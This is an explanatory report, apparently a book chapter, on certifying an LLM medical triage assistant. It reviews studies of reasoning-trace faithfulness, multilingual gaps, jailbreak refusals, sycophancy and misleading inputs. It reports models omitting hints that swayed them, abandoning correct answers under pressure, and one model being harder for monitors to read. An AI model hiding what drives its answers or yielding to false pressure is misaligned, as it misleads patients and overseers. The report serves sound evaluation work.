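This kind of grading can establish that the written steps are sound but not that they are faithful, because a grader would be right to give the calf trace full marks. A statistical guarantee on the steps of a trace has the same limit if it relies on graders' marks. Medical schools can mostly ignore the problem because they assume that trainees' notes reflect what the trainees were thinking. The protocol for a new grading tool, *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, states that the tool assesses the reasoning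 a model expresses and not its faithfulness.

### Changing the question

A model that has memorised a question, or learned what right answers usually look like, may fail when a tester changes the question without changing its medical content.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them, and six models answered both versions of these 68. Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 95.6% to 79.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini. It fell from 80.9% to 42.6% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and by between 26 and 37 percentage points for the other three models.

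Bedi and colleagues take the drops as evidence of pattern matching. That probably explains part of them, but the new version is also harder. In the published example, the correct option had been "Reassurance", so the model now had to reject every treatment on offer instead of recognising the one sensible choice. Human candidates might do worse too, but the study has no clinicians' scores for comparison. With only 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1's true drop could also be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

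In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a much larger test in September 2026. They gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions, first with the answer options and then without, and had an LLM judge compare the free-text answers with the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The only two models specialised for medicine, Google's MedGemma models, had the largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored highest without the options, at about 66%, down from about 90% with them. The test included no GPT-6, Claude or Gemini model.

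Part of this drop may come from the questions. A question such as "Which of the following is the best next step?" can have two sensible answers once the options are removed, but only one is marked correct. Still, the options clearly help models in ways that have little to do with medicine. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 answered 37.7% of questions correctly without seeing the accompanying images. When the testers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score fell to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing among five options.

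Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested for memorisation by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. The best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions. Models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without options. This suggests some memorisation, although a capable model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options. For every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, so memorisation is unlikely to account for most of the score.

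Patients don't supply a list of diagnoses, so the maker of the triage assistant should not rely on multiple-choice scores. A more relevant test would change one decisive finding. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, a set of 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. The cases in each pair differ in one detail that changes the correct diagnosis, and the tester checks whether the model's answer changes too. A tester could do the same with the calf case by removing the swelling in one version and the mention of the sister in another. If the advice changes only when the sister is removed, the tester has found the fault without reading the trace.

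### Removing the evidence for a step

To test a trace itself, researchers can take away something that it cites and see whether the answer moves.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model had to give up to five reasoning steps and attach to each one an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked again. If question *i* has *T*ᵢ steps, and blanking out *C*ᵢ of them one at a time changes the answer, then

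causal density = the average of *C*ᵢ / *T*ᵢ over all questions.

For each of the three models, removing the finding it had cited changed its answer in about 10% of cases.

A faithful trace could also get a low score. A man with crushing chest pain, a cold sweat and an ache in his left arm should go to hospital, and he should still go if any one of the three is missing. A doctor who cited all three would score zero on this test, because removing any one would not change her advice, even though each influenced her. Jiang and colleagues also argue that removing one step at a time cannot distinguish a useless step from one that the others make redundant.

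Afolabi and colleagues also report that blanking out a finding corrected wrong answers more often than it made right answers wrong, which they interpret as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. The difference was statistically significant only for ChatGPT, and its correction rate is based on just the eight questions out of 100 that it had answered wrongly.

Other researchers edit the trace instead of the question. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a 2026 paper, reports that across 486 medical questions, removing any one reasoning step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. Redundancy can explain some of this as well. Barez and colleagues point out the opposite risk. An edited trace may look unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the missing step mattered.

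### Do models disclose what influenced them?

Hint tests avoid the redundancy problem because the tester knows what changed the answer. The tester asks a question, asks it again with a hint pointing to one option, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to that option. Unless the switch was random variation, the hint affected the answer, so a faithful trace should mention the hint.

In the best-known results, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 general and scientific questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's stated opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted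 its rate better than its size did.

The models mentioned the hint far more often in their private reasoning (about 87.5% of cases, by a keyword count) than in the answers shown to the user (about 28.6%). If the triage assistant behaves like this, an examiner who can read the full trace might learn about the sister, but the patient and the nurse probably would not. The percentages are approximate because different ways of classifying the same traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

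Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on medical questions. When they added a hint that a wrong option was correct, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. The hint appeared in about half of Claude's explanations and almost none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. In a separate part of the study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the models' replies to 30 real patient questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models but the laypeople saw little difference, which suggests that patients would be poor at noticing a weak explanation.

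A low score on a hint test is good evidence that a model's traces are unfaithful. Barez and colleagues note that a high score is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a model can mention the hint and still leave out other factors or pad the trace with irrelevant steps.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask a question that matters more to a certifier: does an explanation help an observer predict what the model will do next? They showed a model a short profile, for example of a man with chest pain, and recorded whether it predicted heart disease and why. Five other models then guessed its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. If *A*₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and *A*₁ the share with it, the score is

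(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

the fraction of wrong guesses that the explanation eliminated. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for instance, the score is 0.25.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of profiles, including ones on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations were also more useful than explanations that other, sometimes stronger, models wrote for the same answers. So explanations contain information about how a model decides. But even the best-scoring model's explanations left about two thirds of the wrong guesses uncorrected, and between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. An examiner could use such explanations to choose which cases to test next, but they are not accurate enough to replace the tests.

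### Reading the model's internal activity

In principle, an examiner could look at a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works, instead of what it writes. Barez and colleagues describe research that did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, researchers found one internal route that estimated the sum and others that did more exact addition. Asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

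To test a clinical trace, a researcher would find the activations that correspond to a step such as "possible clot", suppress them, and see whether the advice changes. This could show that the step contributed to the answer, but not that the trace was complete, because the model may have used several routes at once and written down only one. The most detailed methods are slow and scale badly to large models, while less compute-intensive ones give only coarse or correlational results.

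Researchers are working on faster tools. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal state into words at each step of its trace, then train a classifier on those words to recognise unfaithful reasoning. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a test of explanations of model behaviour, interpretability tools brought no improvement on the small model Qwen3-8B, with or without its reasoning mode. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that tested a model's stated reasoning against its internal representations. The maker of the triage assistant probably can't see its rented model's activations.

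### The newest models

Stronger models are not necessarily easier to audit. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. None of the three reports a full set of faithfulness tests, and Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal audits, though less in its more powerful models.

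OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model is better at controlling what it writes in its trace. According to Davies and Bearman, Astra can also complete a much wider range of tasks without writing a trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer. A model that can recognise a heart attack immediately has less need of the steps it then writes down, so those steps may be less faithful.

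These findings come from general tests, not medical ones, and many of the tests were about deliberate evasion. The clinical experiments on traces used models from 2025. It is therefore unclear whether the strongest current models produce more or less faithful clinical traces than the models Afolabi and colleagues tested.

### Must the reasoning be auditable?

Barez and colleagues argue that deploying AI responsibly in sensitive fields requires auditing its reasoning as well as its output. They want anyone who presents a reasoning trace as an explanation in a critical field to publish tests of its faithfulness. They examined 35 medical papers that used reasoning traces, and 14 relied on the trace as a true account of how the model worked.

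The opposing view is that good outcomes are enough, as they are for drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. A clinician's explanation of her own hunch may not be faithful either, and clinicians are licensed anyway. Requiring readable reasoning may also reduce accuracy. The *eLife* review cites work on Med-R1, a medical image model, in which versions trained to answer without writing out their steps scored higher than versions that wrote them out. If an assistant with less readable reasoning misses fewer heart attacks, some patients will die because a certifier rejected it.

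This is a strong argument, but it requires more evidence than makers usually have. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, while most tests of medical LLMs measure agreement with an answer key. A drug is also the same molecule for every patient, whereas each patient sends the assistant a different message. Pharmacologists also use mechanisms when they know them. If they know which liver enzyme breaks down a drug, they can warn against combinations that no trial has tested. Similarly, a certifier would like to use a model's reasoning to predict how the model will handle cases outside the test.

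The two sides would overlook different failures.

| Failure | If the certifier audits only the trace | If the certifier tests only the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice for a wrong reason (the migraine) | Visible to a competent reader | Invisible until a case where the wrong reason leads to wrong advice |
| A hidden influence on the advice (the sister) | Invisible if the trace omits it | Invisible unless testers vary that detail |
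| Correct steps, then advice that contradicts them | Visible if the reader compares the two | Visible |
| A miss in one emergency in 1,000 | Invisible unless clinicians read thousands of traces | Visible with enough cases |
| A shortcut that works only on the test cases | Visible only if the model writes it down | Invisible |

The dispute therefore depends largely on how closely future patients will resemble the test cases. If the resemblance is close and the test is large, a certifier doesn't need to assess the reasoning. Otherwise, sound and faithful reasoning would be valuable, but no current method can establish that a reasoning trace is faithful. For now, a certifier who finds flaws in a trace has good reason to refuse or delay a certificate, but a trace that looks sound does little to justify accepting fewer test cases.

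However, a maker can't use the argument from drugs if its product depends on somebody reading the trace. For example, a company that sells the triage assistant to clinics under the American decision-support exemption is treating the trace as a safeguard. To test that safeguard, the company could give nurses a set of cases in which some of the assistant's advice is wrong, show the trace to half of the nurses, and count how often each group overrules the bad advice. If the nurses who see the trace overrule the bad advice less often, the trace is making the product more dangerous, even if its steps look sound.

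## Does a result in English hold in other languages?

Most of the experiments described so far were in English. The maker of the triage assistant will probably have most of its evidence in English too, but it wants the certificate to cover Spanish and Swahili. Researchers have compared models across languages on a large scale and found that how well an English result carries over depends on the model, the language and who translated the test.

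### Why a model can be worse in one language

Models have had much less Swahili than English text to learn from. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, report that over 92% of the training text for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was in English. The imbalance also affects the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into fragments before a model processes it. A tokenizer built mainly on English may leave an English word whole but cut a Khmer word into many pieces. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, found that models such as Mistral and Qwen were more likely to endorse harmful or biased statements in languages whose words their tokenizers fragmented more. Such languages also tend to have little training text, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

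Medical vocabulary adds another difficulty, because a model that translates every term into the local language may write sentences that no local doctor would. Clinicians consulted for *HealMed*, a benchmark by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), said that Thai doctors keep many technical terms in English because no authoritative Thai version exists, whereas Japanese doctors translate most terms but often keep English abbreviations for blood tests and scans.

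Some models also translate internally. Chen and colleagues examined HuatuoGPT-o1's reasoning traces on 15 questions in each of three languages. All 15 Chinese traces were mainly in Chinese, and seven of the nine visible Japanese traces were mainly in Japanese. But all seven visible Thai traces were mainly in English, even when the answer was in Thai. A Thai nurse would need good English to check the reasoning. A maker can instead put a separate translation program in front of the model, which at least produces a translation that people can inspect.

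Developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests and resist false claims, and they do most of this training in English. A model may therefore know enough medicine in Swahili to pass an exam but lack the caution it shows in English.

### A thousand questions in nine languages

Chen and colleagues spent two years building HealMed and published it in August 2026. They took 1,000 English items from nine existing datasets, used software to translate them into eight other languages, and asked two bilingual medical experts to check and correct every translation. The items include 300 multiple-choice questions, 300 pairs of statements where the model must determine whether one follows from the other, and 400 questions requiring written answers. They tested fourteen models on the first two parts and ten on the third.

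The researchers calculated a "resource gap", which is a model's average accuracy in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese minus its average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The gap was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for the proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini) and 13.6 to 20.8 points for the three medical models. Two general models with published weights, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, both averaged about 65% over all nine languages, but Gemma's gap was 9.7 points and Qwen's was 26.8. A certificate that quoted only the overall average would not show this difference.

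The performance gap between higher- and lower-resource languages is an average, so it doesn't show which languages account for the losses. Thai counts as a lower-resource language, but models did about as well in it as in Japanese or Chinese.

| Language | Average drop from English, questions with fixed answers | Average drop from English, written answers (scale of 1 to 5) | Written answers scoring below 3 |
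|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 10.3% |
| Five other higher-resource languages | 2.1 to 6.5 points | 0.09 to 0.27 | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 points | 0.36 | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 points | 0.94 | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points | 1.26 | 59.7% |

The proprietary models were also less accurate in Zulu than in English, with drops ranging from about 6 points (GPT-5.4) to 13 points (Claude Sonnet 5), averaged over the six datasets with fixed answers. Newer models released since then may have narrowed the gap further.

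Some of the worst results probably have little to do with medical knowledge. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, answered one of 75 Zulu questions correctly on one dataset. Random guessing would have done far better, so the model probably didn't follow the Zulu instructions to reply with a single letter. The cause hardly matters to a patient, but a developer could fix a formatting failure much faster than a gap in medical knowledge.

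On the written answers, GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.93 in both. The other eight models all did worse in the lower-resource languages. Many of the problems concerned language. Half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu answers had faulty medical terminology, and 31% of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages. In Swahili, 16.6% of answers had a safety score of 2 or lower, as did 22.5% in Zulu.

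An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, gave these grades, and the researchers compared its scores with those of medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. In Thai, 95.6% of its scores were within one point of the expert's. In Japanese only 64.4% were, and the judge was too harsh by 0.76 points on average. The researchers did not check it in Swahili or Zulu, where the reported losses are largest. GPT-5.4's near-perfect stability was also measured by a judge from the same company.

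### When the translator decides who passes

Chen and colleagues kept the uncorrected machine translations, so they could run the same models on both versions. For each language and dataset they calculated

shift = (*R* − *M*) − (*R*₀ − *M*₀),

where *R* is accuracy on the reviewed text, *M* is accuracy on the machine translation, and *R*₀ and *M*₀ are the corresponding English scores. The English text was the same in both versions, so subtracting its change removes drift that has nothing to do with translation. Ignoring direction, the average shift was 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, larger than in any higher-resource language. Expert corrections raised some scores and lowered others.

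A system could score 83% on one Zulu version of the exam and 77% on the other. If a certifier set the pass mark at 80%, whether the system passed would depend on the translator, and a maker who was free to choose the translator could try several.

Experts rated the translations 4.72 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and reviewers changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu and 1.8% in Swahili, though a single corrected word can reverse the meaning of a question. Each model answered each item only once, so part of the shift is probably random variation, and a certifier would need repeated runs to measure how much. None of the 23 experts lists an affiliation in Africa, so the reviewed text may differ from what a clinic in Durban would use.

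Translating test questions from English can also exaggerate how much better models do in English. For GlobMed-Bench, the largest comparison of this kind, Yang and colleagues tested 56 models in 12 languages and collected more than 32 million responses. On datasets originally in English, most languages lagged significantly behind English, including ones with plenty of training text. On datasets originally in Spanish, the gaps between Spanish and the other well-resourced languages were notably smaller. This may be because the original version of a question is usually the clearest, but the gaps would also shrink if models were weaker in Spanish than in English. Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu lagged in both comparisons for nearly every model, so translation alone can't account for their results.

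Training can recover part of the lost performance. Yang and colleagues trained small models on medical text in the 12 languages. Performance rose by nearly 40% on average, and more than tripled in the best case for a low-resource language.

A model can also reason worse in another language without being clearly worse at the final diagnosis, so a certifier who compares only diagnoses can miss the difference. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, wrote 180 case descriptions in French and translated them into English, so any advantage of the original text would have favoured French. Two physicians graded five models' diagnoses and reasoning on an 18-point scale. Four models scored lower in French, by 0.37 to 0.91 points, but only one was clearly worse at the final diagnosis. Three of the models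 more often left out relevant alternative diagnoses in French. OpenAI's o3 showed no overall difference, although the physicians agreed poorly on its grades.

### Knowledge and restraint are separate

An exam score does not show whether a model will refuse a dangerous request. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages on 18 tasks, including honesty, privacy and resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. One prompt was a question about what medicine to give for chest pain to avoid an emergency visit. An LLM judge counted how often each model refused.

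| Model | Eight high-resource languages | Russian, Vietnamese, Bengali | Swahili, Hausa, Nepali, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.1% | 52.7% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.9% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 39.6% | 36.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 45.2% | 47.4% | 70.4% |

Refusal rates were not always lowest in the low-resource languages. GPT-4o mini refused more often in them than in the middle group, and the tiny Qwen model refused most often of all. Its comprehension may have been too poor for it to give harmful help, in which case its refusal rate would fall once its Swahili improved. A certifier should therefore consider refusal rates alongside a measure of the model's competence in the same language.

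Honesty declined more consistently. The models were allowed to answer "unsure", and every one was worst at doing so instead of giving a wrong answer in the low-resource group. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did so in 91% of cases in the middle group but only 25% in the low-resource group. For triage, this may be a more serious fault than failing to resist a jailbreak, because most patients never try to trick the assistant but many will describe something it cannot identify.

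*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in Japanese, using 2,345 three-message conversations with each. The conversations began harmlessly and built up to a request that would violate the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. The median safety score fell from about 9.5 out of 10 after the first message to 5.5 after the third. Claude Opus 4.1 stayed above 9 throughout, but some medical models ended below 4.

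The researchers then tested six medical models in English, counting a conversation as safe if all three replies scored above 2. This is a lenient standard, but the models met it in only 14% to 36% of the Japanese conversations and 8% to 16% of the English ones. All six were less safe in English. Medical training seems to be part of the cause. Qwen3-32B had an average safety score of 6.40, while II-Medical-32B, a version of it with further medical training, had 4.85. The six models were unsafe in both languages, so a test in English would have caught the problem.

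### Agreeing with the patient

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. A patient who insists that her chest pain is only indigestion needs an assistant that will disagree if she is wrong. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, found that the extent of sycophancy in three commercial models varied by language.

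Shah and colleagues measured it in 38 languages on six models small enough to run on modest hardware. They gave each model a prompt and two ready-made replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing, and calculated how probable the model found each. For a reply *y* made of *N* tokens *t*₁ to *t*_N, the score is

*S*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of log P(*t*ᵢ given the prompt *x* and the earlier tokens).

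Dividing by *N* stops short replies from winning merely because they are short. The model counts as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scores higher.

All six models were more sycophantic in languages that hardly appear in their training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource ones. The increase ranged from 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. Sarvam-M was no more sycophantic in its low-resource target languages than in high-resource ones, so a developer who works on a language can protect its speakers from this increase. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics, such as illegal activities, as on harmless ones. However, the prompts were not medical, and the method measures which reply a model assigns a higher probability, not what it would write to a patient.

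A model may also give in to pressure for two different reasons, which need different remedies. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) asked three models factual questions in six languages, then challenged each answer. A model that abandons a correct answer needs more resistance to pressure, while one that was wrong to begin with and changes its answer mainly needs better knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B started with a wrong answer and then changed it in about 41% of trials.

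Qwen 2.5 7B was most accurate in English, where it answered 70% of the questions in one dataset correctly, but it abandoned 64% of those correct answers under pressure. In Japanese it answered 60% correctly and abandoned only 10% of those answers. GPT-5.4 mini was more accurate than Qwen in all six languages and abandoned a smaller share of its correct answers in all of them except Japanese. Good results in English therefore don't guarantee that English is the safest language, and a certifier can't rank a product's languages by exam score and test only the lowest-scoring one.

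### The same patient in two languages

*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) came closest to testing what the triage assistant does. Wong described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash, 30 times in each of six languages, and recorded whether the model advised going to the emergency room.

| Language | No location given | "Assume the patient is located in the United States" |
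|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the severity at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10 in every language. When it translated the Japanese message into English before judging it, it advised going to the emergency room in 37% of runs. It gave that advice in 7% of runs when an English message placed the patient in Tokyo, and in none when the message named Mumbai. Wong concludes that the model guesses the country from the language and applies that country's customs. The written reasoning never mentions location, so the trace is also unfaithful.

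His explanation fits most of the figures. But if location alone explained the differences, the six languages should agree once the patient is in the United States, and the rates still ranged from 40% to 97%. The experiment also covers only one model and one ambiguous case, and no doctor said what the right advice was. The question still matters to patients such as a Hindi speaker in San Francisco. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026) reports a similar result in a smaller demonstration. Llama 3.2 gave one gas leak different urgency ratings in different languages, while people from different language groups largely agreed on how urgent such scenarios were.

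Advice that differs between languages can still be correct. A Japanese patient may do better to start at a clinic, and a patient in rural Tanzania may be hours from an emergency department. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, point out that most multilingual benchmarks reuse the original answer key and count any different answer as a mistake. They describe a chatbot for women in India that lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in American markets. American and German-speaking doctors also use different tools to decide whom to treat for osteoporosis.

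Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates facts that should be the same everywhere, such as how a drug works, from advice that may vary. They asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether they preferred answers to stay the same or adapt to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adapting them, while doctors and language-technology researchers were divided. Nobody has tested which approach leaves patients better off.

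HealMed has the same limitation, since its experts checked the translations but not whether each answer suits local drugs and guidelines. Its questions are also typed, self-contained and in one standard form of each language, whereas real patients use dialect, send voice messages and switch languages mid-sentence. CLINIC includes mixed-language text, but only as one of five kinds of noise, and the researchers average the results across all five.

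### What a certificate for one language would require

Before claiming Swahili, the maker of the triage assistant would need at least the following.

1. *Messages from real speakers.* Patients in the places the product will serve write or record them, with quotas for dialects and for mixtures with English. If the maker also uses translated cases, the certificate names the translator and version.
2. *A local answer key.* Clinicians who practise there set the right advice and mark which answers depend on the country.
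3. *Enough emergencies.* Each language needs its own cases, about 4,100 without a miss to claim fewer than one miss in 1,000 in all three languages jointly.
4. *Separate tests of restraint.* Refusals, admissions of uncertainty and resistance to an insistent patient each get a score in Swahili.
5. *A judge that works in Swahili.* Clinicians who speak the language check a sample of the LLM judge's grades.
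6. *Paired cases.* The same patient, in the same stated location, describes the same symptoms in Swahili and in English.

The last item shows whether the assistant misses the same patients in both languages, which separate error rates can't show. Suppose it misses 20 of 1,000 emergencies in English and 20 in Swahili. If they are the same 20 patients, the language makes no difference, but if they are all different, 40 patients would get safe or dangerous advice depending on which language they chose. If *b* is the number of patients missed only in Swahili, *c* the number missed only in English and *n* the number of pairs, the difference between the miss rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the share of patients whose safety depends on the language is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. A certificate should state both. It should also give each language's result separately, because an average depends on how many users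 speak each one.

### Three policies

A regulator could require the maker to certify every language it offers. This is the most informative policy and the most expensive, and the cost per patient is highest for languages with fewer speakers. A company might drop Zulu as a result, even though an imperfect assistant might help Zulu speakers who have no doctor nearby.

The regulator could instead let the maker sell early but restrict use to certified languages. This matches how device law already treats intended use, and it keeps the maker from claiming more than it has tested. But the software has to recognise the language, which is hard when a message is half English and half Swahili. Some patients will also switch to poor English to get an answer, and the maker has probably never tested that kind of English either.

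The third policy is to certify the assistant in English and *route other languages through a certified translator*, so that one English test serves every language. If the translator garbles a share *t* of emergencies and the assistant misses a share *e* of those translated correctly, the patient faces a miss rate of up to *t* + *e*. To keep the total below one in 1,000, the maker could allow one in 2,000 for each part. Showing that both parts meet their limits, with 95% confidence overall, takes 7,376 cases without an error for the assistant and another 7,376 for the translator. Testing the two together on Swahili messages takes 2,995 to show that the total is below one in 1,000 with the same confidence. Separate tests save effort only if many products share the translator.

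Even an accurate translation can change the advice. In Wong's experiment, translating the Japanese message into English raised the rate of emergency advice from 0% to 37%, probably because the patient now appeared to be American. The maker would have to ask patients where they are and include that in the translated message. If the foundation model resembles Qwen 2.5, translating every message into English would also mean using the language in which the model is most sycophantic. However, Pokharel and Agrawal found that telling models to translate internally and reason in English, or simply to reason step by step, reduced sycophancy more than telling them to stand firm. A maker has to test whether either instruction helps its own product.

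Restriction is therefore the best default, and a translator should be allowed only as part of a product that the maker has tested from the patient's message to the advice the patient reads. Instead of an error message, the assistant could show speakers of other languages a fixed page with the local emergency number and a short list of warning signs, written by clinicians and translated by people. Because the page never changes, one bilingual doctor can check all of it in an afternoon, which isn't possible with a chatbot's replies.

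## What do misleading and hostile inputs reveal?

Patients can mislead the triage assistant even in a language it handles well, usually without meaning to. For example, a woman with numb fingers might make typing errors, a man might misread his thermometer or believe something false that he read online, and a frightened father might argue with advice he doesn't want to hear. Very occasionally, somebody deliberately tries to make the assistant fail.

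The sender's intent affects what a certifier can conclude from a test result. Typing errors occur at some rate, so a tester can estimate their effect from a sample, but nobody can draw a random sample of attacks that people have not yet invented.

### The same symptoms, told differently

A triage nurse learns the facts of a case one at a time, in an order that depends on the patient. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between a nurse and a patient. At five points in each conversation, the model had to choose an urgency level from 1 to 5. LLMs wrote 425 of the conversations from hospital records, and emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

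When the models read the complete hospital record instead, their agreement with the correct level was between 0.59 and 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large errors lower the score more than small ones. They did worse with conversations, and hardly improved after the first four lines, in which the patient says what is wrong. Removing those lines changed the results, but removing later ones made almost no difference.

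The models had not simply overlooked the later facts. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT to list warning signs from the rest of the conversation, the two models agreed on about four per case for the most urgent patients. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, the probability of the correct level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value by the end of the conversation. A man who mentions his aching jaw first and the pressure in his chest later would be at risk from such a model.

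In another test, the models and three expert clinicians could wait for more information before choosing a level. On 50 of the LLM-written conversations, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. The main tests ran with extended reasoning switched off, but switching it on made four of the six models worse.

A patient's tone can also change a model's advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang et al., 2026) compared five older models with ten physicians on clinical cases before and after GPT-4o rewrote them to sound more emotional or hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than the physicians, but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the patient used colourful language. Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis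 on cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and that of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 fell by 14.2.

Most of the five models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting tended to make this worse. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite tendency in four earlier models. When messages contained typing errors, extra spaces or dramatic language, those models suggested self-care 7 to 9 percent more often, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. A maker therefore can't assume that untidy messages will make its product more cautious.

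A tester also needs to know how much the answers vary when the question stays the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same trial summaries and asked them pairs of questions, such as whether a treatment works and whether it does *not* work. The two answers reached the same conclusion 72.0% of the time. But when they asked the positive question twice in identical words, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time. Changing the wording therefore added only about four percentage points to a disagreement rate that was already about 24%. The effect of wording was larger in conversations where the patient kept pressing the same view.

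### False information in good faith

A patient with chest pain might paste in a web page that says chest pressure after a meal is always harmless, or the maker's own database could contain a faulty document. In either case, the assistant has to decide how far to trust what it reads.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, each accompanied by reports of the relevant clinical trials. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance, so a model might be given a report that patients had done well on mustard gas.

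This produced 809 altered questions, and none of the nine models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to answer any of them. The models were often unsure about the strange treatments without the trial reports, but when given the reports they mostly followed the false evidence and expressed little doubt. Even when the researchers told the models to be sceptical, every model's share of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the false treatments than for the real ones. While helping to build the test, GPT-5-mini refused three times to write a false report about a toxic substance, but when tested it never refused to draw conclusions from such a report.

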